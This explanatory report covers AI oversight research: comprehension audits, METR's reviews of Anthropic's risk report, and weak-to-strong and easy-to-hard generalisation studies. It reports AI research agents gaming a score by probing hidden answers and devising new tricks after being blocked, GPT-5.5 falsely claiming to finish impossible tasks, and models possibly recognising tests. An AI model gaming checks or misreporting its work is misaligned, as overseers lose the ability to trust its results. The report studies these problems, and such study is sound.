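At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no one has to know everything. The auditors check whether the team understood the work when it approved it. Individuals who do badly should not be punished, since that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

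A company could discover a widespread problem with few audits. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, auditors who pick 17 at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, they need to pick 90. A single failure would prompt them to look more closely.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, much as in early 2024. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level for these changes, and were at 36% of that level for changes with signs of AI use. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so the figures don't prove that people understand less, but they are a reason to investigate.

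Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, and the method has limits even if it works. People can understand a piece of work and still miss its errors, as the readers of Kempe's proof did. The audits also don't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that well. That is reasonable for an examination, but it leaves out much of what a safety assessment should cover. And if an AI system produced a sound safety argument that no human could follow, its developers would fail the audit. The audit would stop them from relying on the argument, but they still wouldn't know whether it was right.

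### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

AI companies already have to make safety judgements of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the company's case about misalignment into eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic gives four arguments for this latter claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of the models themselves.

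Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, earlier models' good behaviour and the new models' good results could both be misleading for the same reason. The four arguments would then provide weaker evidence than four independent ones, as with the ten papers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for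 confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt is the most serious, because if Anthropic's methods would have produced much the same report about a more dangerous model, a reassuring report is weak evidence of safety. The models' limited abilities are a better reason for confidence, since testers can give a model difficult tasks and see whether it fails, as long as it is really trying. But this reason will weaken as models improve.

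The review also shows how much a checker's conclusions depend on what the checker can see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither.

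In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also said that Anthropic's earlier report, from February 2026, had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI doing research and development was very low. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

For the August edition, Anthropic gave METR far more access, including extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

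METR's reviewers still had to use judgement despite the extra access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outside readers can't check the conclusion. The reviewers had seen that evidence, but they found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together.

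## Can skill learned on checkable tasks be trusted on uncheckable ones?

Developers can also train an AI system on tasks people can check, then use it on tasks they can't. If the skill carries over, nobody has to judge the harder work during training. In experiments, skill often carries over to somewhat harder tasks, but less reliably as the gap in difficulty grows. Researchers have a much harder time establishing whether it carries over to tasks nobody can check, because they need the right answers to measure success.

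### Why training favours checkable tasks

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* claims that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, which it calls "verifier's law". Its five requirements for verifiability all affect how much a system can learn from its attempts. If graders disagree about what a good solution is, they may reward opposite things, and if the score tracks quality only loosely, the system learns whatever raises the score. Ranking solutions gives the system credit for improving before it fully succeeds. Fast checks that can run at the same time give it feedback on many attempts.

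The speed of checking limits how many attempts can be scored. If a check takes five seconds, a thousand computers can score about 17 million attempts in a day, while an expert who needs a day to assess a research plan can score only one.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they meet all of these requirements except the one about ranking, so there are few popular tests of hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have failed. The law is better understood as a rule of thumb than as a measured relationship.

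People can make some tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Preparing either one requires someone to know the answers, or at least what a correct answer must do. Wei therefore expects AI to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others. This gap would matter less if skills learned on verifiable tasks carried over to other tasks.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

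Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a related problem at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether a capable AI system could learn to do a task well from a supervisor that often gets it wrong. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers. It became the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
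3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy served as the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, which gives a score of 0.6. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would score 0. The score measures how much of the gap the student closes, not how often it is right or whether it is reliable. In this example, the student still gets 28% of its answers wrong.

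On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% when the two models were closer in ability. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. That task is the closest of the three to real supervision, because developers use models trained on it to score answers when they train chatbots.

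Students can outperform their supervisors because they have already learned a great deal from other text, and the training mostly draws out an ability they already have. For example, a student asked whether film reviews are positive already has some grasp of how positive and negative reviews differ. If the labels contain scattered mistakes, that distinction may fit them better than any rule the student could learn for reproducing the mistakes. But when the supervisor's errors follow a simple pattern, the student can learn that pattern too.

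Burns and colleagues found that the students copied some of their supervisors' errors. To counter this, they added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did not help on every task.

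Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. First, a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it could learn to give its human supervisor's answer instead of the correct one. Their student models had no comparable practice at imitating the small models that supervised them. Second, the students had probably seen text by people doing similar tasks well, but no human text shows how to do a task that no human can do.

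Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) later reported, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, that students often do worse than their supervisors when the examples differ in kind from those used before. The performance gap recovered is then negative. If the student in the example above scored 55%, it would be −0.25. Their remedy is to learn how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes another, which uses a weak model's internal activity to estimate which of its labels to trust. Both remedies may help when the supervisor is sometimes right, but neither produces a correct label for an example that every supervisor gets wrong.

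### From easy problems to hard ones

A developer can avoid bad labels by training only on problems that people can label correctly. This relies on *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which a model applies what it learned on easy problems to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models either easy or hard examples and then tested them on hard questions. Compared with the same model given no examples, easy examples usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard ones did, and ten examples could be enough.

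The effect weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On university science questions, eighth-grade examples (age 13 or 14) gave 74% of the improvement, and third-grade examples (age 8 or 9) gave 57%. Easy examples can still be the better choice when experts mislabel many of the hard ones. In one test, easy examples gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

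Like Burns and colleagues, Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge the models already had. They could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions and their answers in their original training.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to carry over the ability to check answers, rather than the ability to find them, from easy problems to harder ones. They trained an evaluator on solutions to competition mathematics problems from the easiest three of five difficulty levels, then used it to score attempts at problems from all five. A small model trained on those scores solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test, up from 28.8%.

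Almost all of this gain came from the easy problems. The model solved 26 more problems than before, but only three of them were among the 262 at levels 4 and 5, where its accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%.

The evaluator was more useful for choosing between finished solutions. When a larger model made 1,024 attempts at each problem, weighting the attempts by the evaluator's scores gave 52.5% on the full test. The advantage over a simple majority vote was greater on harder problems. The result was similar in programming, where an evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose among sixteen programs for each interview-level problem. Its choices passed every test 10.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% when only one program was available. On competition-level problems, the figure rose from 0% to 3%. So some checking skill carried over, but these models still failed most of the hard problems.

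### Why later studies disagree

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of AI models had answered them, then split each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and as the gap widened, the trained models sometimes did worse than they had before training. On one large set of academic questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups, but their performance fell quickly in the harder half.

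Studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that models often don't fail on the questions people consider hard, and they suspect that earlier studies overestimated the effect by relying on human ratings. For supervision, however, human ratings are arguably more relevant, because people can label a question correctly only if it is easy for them. Training on easy questions could be very useful for questions that are hard for people but easy for the model. The new results are a stronger warning about questions that are hard for both.

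The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to reproduce correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that the basic version of this method was the only one tested that did not improve results on harder cases after training on easier ones, and that reinforcement learning did best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems did not improve on harder ones, though training on hard problems also helped with easy ones.

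*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that models trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics generally did worse than those trained on a broad mixture. The study of different methods found that models had more trouble when the same procedure appeared in a new form than when the problems became longer. This matters because an uncheckable task may differ from the training tasks in kind. Planning a ten-step delivery route is a longer version of planning a three-step one, but deciding whether a safety argument is sound is a different sort of problem.

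### AI agents study the problem themselves

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research how to train a small model on labels from an even smaller one. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings with little human direction. The small model's main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered the least of the gap between weak and strong performance.

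The agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap after five days and about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23%. The comparison favours the agents, because they worked for a combined 800 hours and could invent new methods. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to suit that test.

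The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, which is better evidence that the agents had found something general. Another method worked on mathematics but not programming. One of the leading methods made no clear difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math tasks, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming tasks, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

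As verifier's law would suggest, the agents made rapid progress because a computer could score every attempt against known answers. The result shows that AI can automate research that has such a score, but not that the methods work where no score exists. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually devise the scores too, and warn that a flaw in one would then affect all the research that used it.

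### The missing answer key

All of these experiments use hard tasks whose answers someone knows. Burns and colleagues needed correct answers to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. If nobody could check the work, a supervisor could not calculate the performance gap recovered or know whether the student had surpassed the supervisor or copied it. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable labels.

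Some tasks are too hard for people but still have known answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked people and models which of two blog posts a man had written. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the answers. People were right 60% of the time. The researchers then had a model label its own training examples without human help, by searching for labels that were logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. The resulting system was right 80% of the time.

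Formal proof allows a similar test. Researchers could train a system on theorems that people can prove, test it on theorems that nobody has proved, and check the results with a proof assistant. Such tests can show whether skill carries over to tasks beyond human ability. But because the tasks can still be checked by other means, the tests don't show whether the skill carries over to tasks that can't be checked at all.

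The method used for the blog posts can also find the wrong pattern. The same researchers made up a rule that poems mentioning the sun are better, then asked a model to label the better poem in each pair without telling it the rule. The model did no better than guessing, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The researchers could see the failure because they had written the rule. On a task with no answer key, people could mistake labels that consistently follow the wrong pattern for correct ones.

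### Choosing a stand-in task

Developers who can't score the task they care about can train a system on a similar task that they can score. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the system is meant to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, but it is trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both tasks require understanding how models behave, so skill at one might carry over to the other. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system may only become good at predicting their results.

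To find out whether the skill has carried over, somebody has to judge the experiments that the system designs, and the developers chose a stand-in because they could not do that reliably. A high score on the stand-in doesn't help, since a system whose skill did not carry over would also have one. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways out:

- Researchers could learn to judge the true task, for example with debate or another oversight method. They could then also train on it directly, though a stand-in might still be cheaper.
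- Researchers could develop a theory that predicts when skill carries over. They could test its predictions on pairs of tasks that are both checkable before relying on it for tasks that aren't.

A theory would have to explain why skill carries over to uncheckable tasks, since a pattern observed on checkable tasks may not hold beyond them. Burns and colleagues likewise argue that where mistakes would be very harmful, people need to understand when and why a method works, in addition to having good benchmark results.

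Alignment research already relies on proxy measures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception. The best methods significantly reduced them. However, Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

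### Could broad training be enough?

A more optimistic view is that a system trained on a wide enough range of checkable tasks may acquire general skills that also work on uncheckable ones, so developers don't need to find the right stand-in. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for this suggestion. It is plausible because habits such as looking for counterexamples and reconsidering a failed approach are useful in many fields. AI systems are also already good at some tasks without exact answers, such as writing.

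Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a poor example. People can't define good writing exactly, but they can usually recognise it, so developers can train on human judgements of it directly. A system's skill at writing may come from that training rather than from training on mathematics and code. This explanation would not work where human judgement is systematically wrong.

An experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Developers could train one copy of a model on a broad range of checkable tasks and give another copy no such training. Neither copy would get human feedback on, say, experimental design. Experts would grade experiments designed by each copy without knowing which had produced them. If the first copy did much better, and its advantage grew as developers added more kinds of checkable task, that would support the optimistic view. If it improved only at mathematics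 and code, that would count against this view.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ended. The model can't have read the solution, but the researchers know how the work turned out. They also suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. Researchers could try several stand-ins on such problems to learn which kinds carry over. The tests would still cover only problems that somebody had solved or judged, but repeated success across very different fields would make a sudden failure elsewhere less likely.

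### Ability and honesty may not carry over together

Even if a system's ability carries over, its honesty about its own mistakes may not. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, or reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, or reporting what is true. A system can be honest but wrong, or it can present an answer as certain despite having low confidence in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system gets 80 of 100 hard tasks right and never flags an answer as doubtful. Another gets 60 right but flags 36 of its 40 mistakes and none of its correct answers. If a user accepts every unflagged answer, 20% of the accepted answers from the first system will be wrong, compared with about 6% from the second. On tasks that users can't check, the less capable system may be safer.

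Training on checkable tasks may not establish this kind of honesty. When the check is perfect, a system that tries to be right earns the same rewards as one that tries to satisfy the checker. The two behave differently only when the check is missing or wrong, so a good record on checked tasks is not enough to tell which kind of system training has produced.

Methods that improve accuracy can also make confidence less informative. The extra term that Burns and colleagues used rewards a student for being confident, which helped it reject bad labels but could also make it confident in wrong answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats calibration as a separate problem from accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right on, for instance, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The analysis suggests that a student's calibration depends partly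 on its supervisor's, so an overconfident supervisor may make its student overconfident too.

Honesty is easier to test than ability in one respect, because a researcher can set a task that is impossible by design and know, without an answer key, that any claim to have completed it is false. In a test of this kind, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished impossible coding tasks. But a system could learn to recognise impossible tasks and admit failure on them while still overstating its success on tasks that are possible but very hard. Bowkis and colleagues think cheating and false claims get worse as tasks get harder, which would be a bad sign for tasks that people can't check.

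Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether existing methods can draw out a model's real level of confidence. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no objectively right answer. A good method would show high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the politics. Neither the methods they tried that use no labels nor the one trained only on simple statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, did this reliably.

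The researchers also edited some of the mathematics prompts to mention a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This made the methods less accurate, because they partly picked up on the agreement instead of the mathematics. Combining methods helped only somewhat. The researchers found these failures because they had the answers to the problems and had added the misleading cue themselves.
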